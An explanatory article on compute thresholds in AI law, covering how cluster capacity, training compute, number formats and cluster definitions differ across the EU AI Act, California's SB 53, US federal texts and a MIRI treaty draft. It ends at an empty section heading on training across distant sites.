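# Reporting and registration thresholds for AI computing infrastructure

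## Clusters, training runs and the duties a law can attach to them

An infrastructure threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is the amount of AI computing hardware a company or other body can hold before a law places duties on it. Lawmakers can measure the hardware in operations per second, chips or megawatts of electrical power. The duty is usually to tell the authorities where the hardware is, how much of it there is and who uses it. The United States government proposed a rule of this kind in 2024, and some proposals would cover groups of as few as 16 chips.

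The better-known threshold in AI law is for training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train one model. The European Union's AI Act includes such a threshold, and so did the US executive order on AI of October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recounts that President Trump later revoked the order. The two kinds of threshold reflect a disagreement about whether a legal duty should begin when someone holds enough hardware to train a powerful model, or only when someone uses it to train one.

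### Chips, servers, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor whose circuits suit the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. The usual reference point is the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) introduced as its ninth-generation data centre processor. Google and Amazon also design AI chips.

A server is one machine that houses several such chips together with memory, network connections and the ordinary processors that feed them data. NVIDIA lists H100 servers with four or eight chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. What counts as one machine is less clear in newer designs such as the GB300 NVL72, which fills a whole rack with 72 chips. The links between the chips are so fast that NVIDIA describes the rack as acting like a single massive GPU (graphics processing unit, the family of processors to which its AI chips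 belong). A regulator therefore learns little from counting machines, since two eight-chip H100 servers hold 16 chips and one GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72.

A computing cluster is a set of machines networked so they can work on one job. A data centre is the building or campus that houses it, including the power supply and cooling. One data centre can contain several clusters, and each law defines the boundary of a cluster differently. The *Data Centers* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers 99 AI sites, which range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. The computing equipment at these sites has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

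A large cluster of AI chips is not always suited to the most demanding AI work. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, an older database, some owners leave out the networking this work needs, and many use their clusters for tasks unrelated to AI.

### Speed, totals and number formats

A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (OP/s), and the size of a training run is measured in total operations (OP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed. Much of the literature instead uses FLOP/s and FLOP, where a FLOP is a floating-point operation, a calculation on numbers whose decimal point can move. The speed and the total are easy to mix up. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a careful law-review article, defines FLOPS as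 operations per second and two pages later uses the same word for the size of a training run.

A cluster's capacity is the maximum number of operations per second (OP/s) it could theoretically perform. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives the standard calculation, which multiplies the number of chips by the top speed of each. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion OP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them have a capacity of just under 10¹⁸ OP/s.

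No real job reaches that figure, because chips stall while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and parts fail. Utilisation is the share of theoretical capacity that a job achieves. If a job on those 1,000 chips had a utilisation of 40 per cent, they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A chip can be busy all day and still have low utilisation. Capacity is the same however the hardware is used, but a training total also depends on utilisation and time, so it cannot be calculated from the hardware alone.

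Even a chip's theoretical speed depends on the number format. Computers store numbers in bits, and more bits give more precision. AI models work surprisingly well with less precise arithmetic, so developers have moved from 16-bit numbers towards 8-bit and even 4-bit ones. On the H100, switching from 16 to 8 bits halves the storage each number needs and doubles the speed, to about 1,980 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's specification table lists twice that speed because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that saves work when a developer has set a fixed share of the numbers to zero. According to a small note on the datasheet, speeds without sparsity, which engineers call dense speeds, are half as high. The published speeds for this one chip therefore differ by a factor of four, so a threshold in OP/s is ambiguous unless it specifies the number format and whether to include sparsity.

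The spread is wider with newer hardware. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 160 × 10¹⁸ OP/s for 16-bit numbers, 700 × 10¹⁸ for 8-bit numbers and 1,400 × 10¹⁸ for 4-bit training. The site's rating is nearly nine times as high for 4-bit training as for 16-bit numbers.

Analysts often avoid such numbers by counting in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because developers now use it widely, both to train models and to run them. It says another choice would seldom matter much, because speed usually rises in proportion as the format shrinks.

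Rubin is an exception. If NVIDIA's ratings are dense speeds, the 40,000-chip site amounts to roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed but about 160,000 by 16-bit speed. Even with a well-chosen format, comparing chips by speed leaves out memory and the links between chips. Both matter a good deal for running models, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that takes them into account.

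### Training and inference

A model is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds in a batch of data, measures the error in the model's predictions, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce that error, adjusts them all slightly and repeats the process with the next batch. A training run is the whole series of these steps.

Large training runs need thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. One H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in several laws. Memory is the other constraint. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes five chips.

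The chips must exchange results throughout training. Usually, groups of chips process different slices of the data at each step, then combine their corrections so that every copy of the model changes in the same way before the next step begins. If the links are slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle until the last correction arrives. H100s in the same server therefore have a special connection that carries 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as the standard one, and the servers also need a fast network between them.

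It also explains why large-scale training has been easy to locate so far. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wrote that with the technology of the time a large training run required chips in the same place, and that developers trained advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use thousands of high-end chips over several months as a yardstick for "large-scale" work.

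Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took, and copies of the model can serve different users from different buildings without synchronizing with each other. But for a widely used system, total inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

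The same chips can train AI models and run them, and an operator can switch a cluster between the two uses. A company could therefore own a very large cluster, use it only to run other firms' models, and never come near a training-compute threshold. An infrastructure threshold would still apply to that company, which could be a merit or a defect depending on the law's purpose.

### Five parties to one cluster

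"The company with the chips" can refer to as many as five companies. Suppose that Harrow, a leasing firm, buys 8,000 H100s and has them delivered straight to a hall owned by Pell, a property company that supplies the power and cooling. Northgate, a cloud company, leases the chips from Harrow and the hall from Pell, wires the chips into a cluster and sells time on it. Marlow, an insurer, rents the whole cluster for three months and, having no AI researchers, hires a laboratory called Tern to train a model there. Harrow is the chip owner, Pell the building landlord, Northgate the cluster operator, Marlow the customer and Tern the model developer.

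A regulator would have to combine information from several companies. Harrow has the invoices and knows the number of chips, but may not know how Northgate has connected them. Pell can read the electricity meter (the chips alone can draw 5.6 megawatts), but may not know what is using the power. Northgate can calculate the cluster's capacity and knows that the customer is Marlow, but may never have heard of Tern. Only Tern knows for certain how many operations went into the model, but Northgate could make a fair estimate. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could tell training from inference, and add up the operations, from technical and billing data that they mostly hold already.

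Real arrangements are often simpler. Some AI companies own and run the data centres where they train. Others rent because building has a high upfront cost, or have an exclusive partnership with one of the largest cloud companies. Still, the owner and the user are different companies often enough that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the computing power that leading developers use separately from what they own. Epoch AI also studies data centres from satellite images, and finds that it may remain unclear both who owns the chips and who uses them.

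### Triggers and duties

A threshold is a level on a scale, such as 10,000 chips. A trigger is the fact that brings a legal duty into force, and it usually includes a threshold. Examples are owning a cluster of more than 10,000 chips and starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither is harmful in itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that lawmakers use training compute as a filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. An infrastructure threshold is a coarser filter, because the hardware's holder may not have trained anything yet.

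A trigger can lead to light or heavy duties. Reporting, the lightest of the usual duties, means telling an authority about something. Northgate, for example, might have to send a government department the location and capacity of its cluster every quarter. Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping, where a company stores information about its customers and hands it over only when the law requires it, for instance in response to a warrant. Reporting also differs from disclosure, which Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) define in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* as sharing information with the public.

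Registration puts a person or organization on an official list. According to Guha and colleagues, the registrant files information with the government about its activities or its holdings, "including facilities or other assets". It often pays a fee and often has to update the entry when something important changes. Most such schemes require it to register before it starts the activity, and failing to do so can bring a fine or a heavier penalty. Computing hardware easily counts as a facility or asset of this kind, although the AI registration proposals that Guha and colleagues discuss are about models.

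Light duties also need enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a 2020 article in *Science* by Charles Piller, which reported that sponsors had broken the reporting rules in almost 55 per cent of a sample of trials. The penalties could run to thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

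Licensing is the heaviest of the three duties. The activity is illegal until an authority permits it, and the authority normally examines the applicant against a standard first. Under a licensing law, Northgate could not switch on its 8,000 chips until an official approved, and the official could refuse. Licensing infrastructure has had support within the industry. Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft's blueprint for AI regulation called for licences for large models and for the data centres that host them.

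The name a law gives one of these duties can be misleading about how strict it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing each product's costs and benefits and approving it, which is effectively licensing. The US rules for medical devices combine registration and licensing. Every manufacturer must register with the Food and Drug Administration and list its products. The lowest-risk devices then face only general controls once they are on the market, while riskier ones may need the agency's approval before sale.

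## How a capacity threshold differs from a training-compute threshold

Either kind of threshold can trigger reporting, registration and licensing duties. The European Union and California both chose training compute, so their laws are the obvious comparison for a capacity threshold.

### Training-compute thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training. Article 51 presumes that a model above the threshold is as capable as the most advanced ones and so poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model is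 not among the most capable despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for some other AI systems but did not change Article 51. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

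The threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. The law covers anyone who has trained a model using that much computation, or who has started training one and intends to use that much. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with large revenues have further duties. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a news article from that September, still gives the threshold as 10²⁶. In November, California published proposals for more AI safety legislation, which Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes as recommendations.

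Some models fall between the two thresholds. The Austrian regulator RTR put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Training compute is a stand-in for a model's capabilities that a developer can estimate before training. Regulating capabilities themselves would be more direct, but Belfield explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it. By then someone may already have misused or stolen it.

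The stand-in works because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, along with the number of parameters and the amount of data, the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Training compute also captures both size and data in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act. For many language models, the European Commission (2025) accepts the approximation

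C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.7 × 10²³ operations.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several other reasons for the choice. Training a model requires computation, the amount used is objective, and outsiders can in principle verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, because only rich organizations can afford to cross it.

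Training compute is much less closely linked to particular abilities than to prediction error. GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from how testers score answers, since a nearly correct sum still counts as wrong. But a user may also care only whether the answer is right. In either case, total training compute gives a regulator a rough idea of a model's general ability but little warning of a specific dangerous skill.

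Computing capacity is a less direct indicator of a model's capability than training compute. It shows how large a model someone could train, and that size gives a rough idea of how capable the model might be.

### Converting capacity into a training total

The Commission also lets providers calculate training compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the top speed of each chip and U the utilisation. The number of chips multiplied by their top speed is the cluster's capacity, so the formula amounts to

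training compute = capacity × utilisation × time.

A cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ OP/s, the threshold for clusters in the 2023 US executive order, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed. At a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster with a tenth of the capacity would take ten times as long.

| Capacity | H100s needed (16-bit speed) | Time to 10²⁵ at 40% | Time to 10²⁶ at full speed | Time to 10²⁶ at 40% |
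|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ OP/s | about 1,010 | 289 days | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10¹⁹ OP/s | about 10,100 | 29 days | 116 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁰ OP/s | about 101,000 | 2.9 days | 11.6 days | 29 days |

Northgate's cluster of 8,000 H100s, from the earlier example, has a capacity of about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ OP/s. If Tern trains on it for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the run uses about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Tern would pass the EU threshold on day 37 but would need a full year to reach California's. Northgate would still have less than a tenth of the hardware needed to reach 10²⁰ OP/s.

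The size of a cluster cannot be calculated from a model's training compute alone. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which comes to 6.5 × 10²³ operations at 50 per cent utilisation. A developer could have reached the same total by spending those hours on 1,000 chips in about 15 days or on 100 chips in about 154 days.

A training total also depends on the number format the developer used, whereas a capacity threshold has to specify a format in advance. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so if Tern switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, its training total for the same 90 days would double.

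### Four combinations

The table below combines a capacity threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The clusters are invented, but their sizes are realistic. The totals assume 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation.

| | A training run above 10²⁶ operations | No training run above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity above 10²⁰ OP/s** | A laboratory trains one model on 200,000 H100s for 30 days: about 2 × 10²⁶ operations | A cloud company uses 150,000 H100s only to run finished models for its customers |
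| **Capacity below 10²⁰ OP/s** | A laboratory trains one model on 50,000 H100s for 90 days: about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | A company trains a model with as many operations as Llama 3 405B on 10,000 H100s: about 111 days |

Only the training-compute threshold covers the 90-day run on 50,000 chips. The run takes longer than it would on a larger cluster, but the resulting model could be just as capable. A lawmaker could catch such runs by lowering the capacity threshold. To cover every run that reaches 10²⁶ operations within 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the threshold would have to be about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, or roughly 32,000 H100s. For the EU's 10²⁵ operations, it would have to be about 3,200 H100s. Allowing for 180-day runs would halve both figures and require many more owners to report.

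By contrast, only the capacity threshold covers the inference-only cluster. If the company stopped serving customers and used all 150,000 chips for training, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. Listing the cluster would therefore help a government that wants to know who could train a powerful model at short notice, but it would be of little use to one that only wants to know about new models.

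A capacity threshold can also cover hardware that isn't used for general-purpose AI. The Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations. This exceeds the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a first indication that a model is general-purpose, but the model falls outside the rules because it can only do one kind of task. Officials can make this exception because they are assessing a particular model, whereas they couldn't tell from the number of chips in a data centre whether the chips will be used for weather models or chatbots.

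### Timing and evidence

A capacity threshold can apply as soon as an operator has installed and connected the chips, or earlier if the law covers planned purchases. It continues to apply until the operator sells or dismantles enough of them.

A training-compute threshold could take effect too late if it applied only after the total had passed the limit. A cluster of 10²⁰ OP/s passes the EU threshold in less than three days. Duties under the AI Act and SB 53 can therefore begin before the total reaches the threshold. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission reasons that developers allocate chips before a large run, so they should also estimate the total by then and notify if the estimate reaches the threshold. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use more than 10²⁶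 operations.

In both cases the early duty depends on the developer's plans, which can change. If a developer decided midway to extend a run, a cluster of 10²⁰ OP/s could add almost 5 × 10²⁵ operations within the two-week notice period. The government would at least have known that the cluster existed if a capacity report had been filed months earlier.

To establish capacity, an inspector needs the number of chips, their model and their published speed, and can check all three while the hardware is in place, although how the chips are connected is harder to establish. The evidence for a training total is mostly in the developer's own records. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent if the developer documents its assumptions. That is sensible when the run has not finished, but it means an acceptable estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. For example,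 a reported total of 9 × 10²⁴ could be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Regulators also cannot easily check the estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, reports that the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' own figures and that none has set up an independent technical method to verify them. The most practical source available today is the billing data that cloud companies already hold, but each company's data cover only its own customers, and no such data exist for chips that developers own.

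Software can also recognize training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which it did so with 95 per cent accuracy for ten types of model. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are. Electricity readings alone are less informative, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run.

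California's lawmakers seem to have been aware that outsiders may struggle to verify which developers are covered. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the reviewers must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify this.

Capacity data would help with this check. Suppose Tern rents Northgate's whole cluster for 90 days and reports a total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. At full speed the cluster could have performed about 6.2 × 10²⁵, so the reported total implies only 15 per cent utilisation. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or a long delay, but the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips did. It would need to know the cluster's capacity to ask that question. Belfield likewise sees reports on large data centres as a way to find undeclared training runs.

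### Weaknesses of training compute, and whether capacity shares them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. Training compute has become a less reliable metric for several reasons, and using capacity instead helps with only some of them.

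**Algorithmic progress.** Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a submission to the US government from a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computation needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and would no longer be covered by California's threshold.

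A capacity threshold has the same weakness. After the same two years, a cluster of 10²⁰ OP/s could produce the model in under four days instead of 29. A cluster an eighth as large could produce it in the original 29 days, and its owner would not have to report.

According to Ansari, the training compute of the leading models doubles about every six months, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months.

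Capacity has one small advantage here. The Commission tells providers to leave computation spent on exploratory research out of their training-compute totals, even when the research leads to more efficient training. The totals therefore omit some of the work that makes a training-compute threshold obsolete. The chips used for this research still count towards a cluster's capacity.

**Reinforcement learning.** Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text, used to account for most of the computation in training. Developers now often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, software or people grade them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. MIRI pointed out that further training can greatly improve a model in one area without adding much to its total training compute.

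Both laws count this stage. SB 53 explicitly includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) and reinforcement learning, and the Commission includes nearly everything that contributes to a model's abilities. For example, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, but it can leave out the training of a separate model that grades the samples. Outsiders have more trouble counting this stage, because published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run.

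A second company can also do the extra training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, that limit is 8 × 10²⁴, which Northgate's 8,000 chips could reach in 29 days.

A capacity threshold avoids the accounting because it applies whatever stage of training the chips are used for. But it would miss Northgate as well, unless it were set far below 10²⁰ OP/s. Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to spread across separate clusters, since making the attempts is a form of inference and each cluster can send back its results.

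In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "parent" model, which gives the student some of the parent's abilities using little compute. The Commission counts the compute used to generate those answers towards the student's total, unless the answers are publicly accessible, but does not count the compute used to train the parent.

By a rough calculation, that adds little. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a parent model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 5 × 10²². Together, these steps use less than a tenth of the EU threshold, and about 1,000 H100s could finish them in 25 days.

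A cluster of that size would be 100 times too small to meet a capacity threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s. The threshold might cover the cluster where the parent model was trained, but that would not help the government identify who had made the student. A capacity threshold is therefore no better than a training-compute threshold for distilled models.

A trained model can often do better if it uses more computation to answer a question. MIRI cited OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, as a demonstration. This computation, called inference, doesn't count towards the training total, so two companies with the same model have the same total even if one can run it a thousand times as much.

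The clearest advantage of a capacity threshold is that it reflects how many copies of a model could run at once. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 20 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 10²⁰ OP/s could generate about 100 million tokens per second, enough for two million copies of the model each writing 50 tokens per second, though memory limits could reduce these figures. A government worried about AI systems working in very large numbers would learn more from the cluster's capacity than from the model's training compute.

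Capacity shows how much inference a company could do, but not which model it runs or for what purpose. Answering a single difficult question may also take only a few servers running for a few days, and their capacity would be far below any threshold near 10²⁰. MIRI therefore asked the US government to collect other information from cluster operators besides capacity, including the share of each cluster's work that went to training and to inference.

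A capacity threshold works less well than a training-compute threshold when a developer spreads a training run over several sites. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on four clusters of 30,000 H100s each. Together the clusters could reach 10²⁶ operations in 24 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or in 49 days if slow connections between the sites halved utilisation. The training total includes the work at all four sites, so the developer crosses California's threshold either way. Each cluster has a capacity of only about 3 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, so a capacity threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s covers the hardware only if the law treats the four clusters as one.

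## What counts as one computing cluster

A law that sets its threshold per cluster needs a rule for where one cluster ends and the next begins, as the example of the four linked sites shows.

Three US texts and one proposed treaty define a computing cluster in different ways. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required holders of large clusters to report them and gave a provisional definition. The Commerce Department proposed a revised definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). California's SB 1047 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) used much of the order's wording to decide which cluster operators would have had to check on their customers, but the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (LegiScan, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). *An International Agreement to Prevent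 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would put AI chips under the supervision of a coalition led by the United States and China.

| | Executive order (2023) | Proposed US rule (2024) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | MIRI draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Must be in a single data centre | No test | No test | Being in one place is enough |
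| **Links** | Must be "transitively connected" above 100 Gbit/s | Must be "transitively connected" above 300 Gbit/s | Must be "transitively connected" above 100 Gbit/s | More than 25 Gbit/s in total is enough, and so is being networked to work together |
| **Capacity** | 10²⁰ OP/s | More than 10²⁰ OP/s | At least 10²⁰ OP/s | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| **Counting rules** | Integer or floating-point operations | The same, without sparsity; a multiply-accumulate is two operations | Integer or floating-point operations | 990 trillion OP/s at 16 bits, or an equivalent score, per H100-equivalent |
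| **Connection with training** | Capacity "for training AI" | Capacity "for AI training" | "Can be used for training" AI | None |

### Links and locations

Machines are "transitively connected" if each can reach every other, directly or through machines in between, over links that are all fast enough. Suppose four servers stand in a row, with these link speeds in gigabits per second:

A — 400 — B — 200 — C — 50 — D

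With a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, A, B and C form one set, even though no cable runs from A to C. D is outside the set because its only link is too slow. With a threshold of 300 Gbit/s, only A and B form a set. Servers in a real cluster connect through switches, and hardly any two are cabled directly to each other, so almost no clusters would qualify under a law that counted only direct links.

The links in new AI clusters are much faster than both US thresholds. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the chips in its Fairwater data centres connect to each other at 800 Gbit/s. Raising the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would therefore change little inside such a data centre. It would mainly exclude machines with links between those speeds, such as 200 Gbit/s. The Commerce Department asked for comments on the new figure but gave no reason for it.

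The US texts don't specify whether to measure the total speed between two sites or the speed between individual machines. Two buildings may share a bundle of fibres that carries thousands of gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total, while any one machine can send far less to a machine in the other building. MIRI's draft uses the total, so three links of 10 Gbit/s between separate machines count as 30 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not cross it by accident. A typical home connection uploads at about 0.06 Gbit/s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The threshold is roughly 400 times faster.

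The executive order covers machines only if they are in one data centre and have fast links, so the location test narrows its definition. In the MIRI draft, location widens the definition, because chips in one place count together even if nothing connects them. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building.

The draft covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which, read literally, includes 17 H100s in 17 different cities. That reading would make the draft's definition of a networked cluster pointless, so the drafters presumably meant chips that share a location, a network or a job.

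### The number-format problem

None of the three US texts specifies a number format. For the H100, counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones halves the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. The choice of format matters much more for NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip. The table uses speeds without sparsity.

| Chip and number format | Speed of one chip (OP/s) | Chips needed for 10²⁰ OP/s |
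|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 50,500 |
| Rubin, 64-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | about 3 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 25,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit integer | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 400,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit floating-point | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | about 5,700 |
| Rubin, 4-bit floating-point | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,860 |

At 4-bit speed, 40 racks of Rubin chips are enough. They would take up only about 7 per cent of NVIDIA's example 100-megawatt site.

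All three US texts refer to a cluster's "theoretical maximum", which suggests using the fastest number format. NVIDIA lists the 4-bit speed in the table as a training speed, so the most natural reading puts the reporting threshold for Rubin at about 2,860 chips. But a company that trains only with 16-bit numbers could argue that the 4-bit speed is irrelevant and that it has nothing to report until it has 25,000 chips.

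The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" leaves a similar gap. A Rubin rack processes 8-bit integers (whole numbers) at a seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed, according to specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. A regulator would presumably use the higher figure, although the texts do not require this.

The 2024 proposal did settle two other questions. It excludes sparsity, which rules out the highest speed that NVIDIA advertises for Rubin, 5 × 10¹⁶ OP/s for 4-bit inference. Using that speed would have lowered the requirement to 2,000 chips. The proposal also counts a multiply-accumulate, the calculation D = A × B + C, as two operations (one multiplication and one addition), as is usual in the industry. Counting it as one would double every number in the table's last column. For an H100, each clarification removes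 a possible factor of two. The choice between 16-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the proposal left open, makes a much larger difference for Rubin.

MIRI's draft comes closer to a solution. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100 scores 15,840 TPP at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles its speed.

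The number of H100-equivalents in a Rubin chip depends on the bit length used, because its 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed. The chip scores 64,000 TPP at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits, which makes it 4.0 or 8.8 H100-equivalents. A holder would therefore cross MIRI's limit of 16 with four chips under the lower score or two under the higher one. The draft doesn't specify which score to use.

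A drafter could fix this by specifying that each chip's highest TPP counts. The US threshold, read as 16-bit speed, would then become 1.6 billion TPP. That is about 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubin chips, regardless of which number format their owner uses.

### Six hard cases

The next table applies the four definitions to hypothetical clusters. It uses each H100's 16-bit speed without sparsity and assumes 400 Gbit/s links within each network.

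| | Executive order | Proposed US rule | SB 1047 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus, 60,000 H100s each, with 400 Gbit/s links between them | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Four distant sites, 30,000 H100s each, with 400 Gbit/s links between them | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Ten tenants in one hall, 12,000 H100s each, on separate networks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
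| A scientific supercomputer with 10,000 Rubin chips | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| An inference fleet of 150,000 H100s on one network in one data centre | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| 120,000 H100s in one hall, on two separate networks of equal size | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

MIRI's draft covers all six mainly because its limit is so low. A capacity of 10²⁰ OP/s is about 6,300 times the draft's limit of 16 H100s, so every building, site and tenant in the table exceeds it on its own. How the draft groups chips matters only for much smaller holdings.

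The executive order requires "a single datacenter", but people use "data centre" for both a single building and a whole campus, so it is unclear whether the two buildings would qualify. Developers already train models across neighbouring buildings. Google did so for Gemini 2.5, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that the company intends to treat an entire campus as one system. Under the 2024 proposal and SB 1047, only the links between the buildings matter. If those ran at 200 Gbit/s, the buildings would count as one cluster under SB 1047 and two under the 2024 proposal.

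The number format could matter more than either the campus or the links. At 8-bit speed, each building has a capacity of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ OP/s, so each exceeds the threshold on its own.

### Training across distant sites

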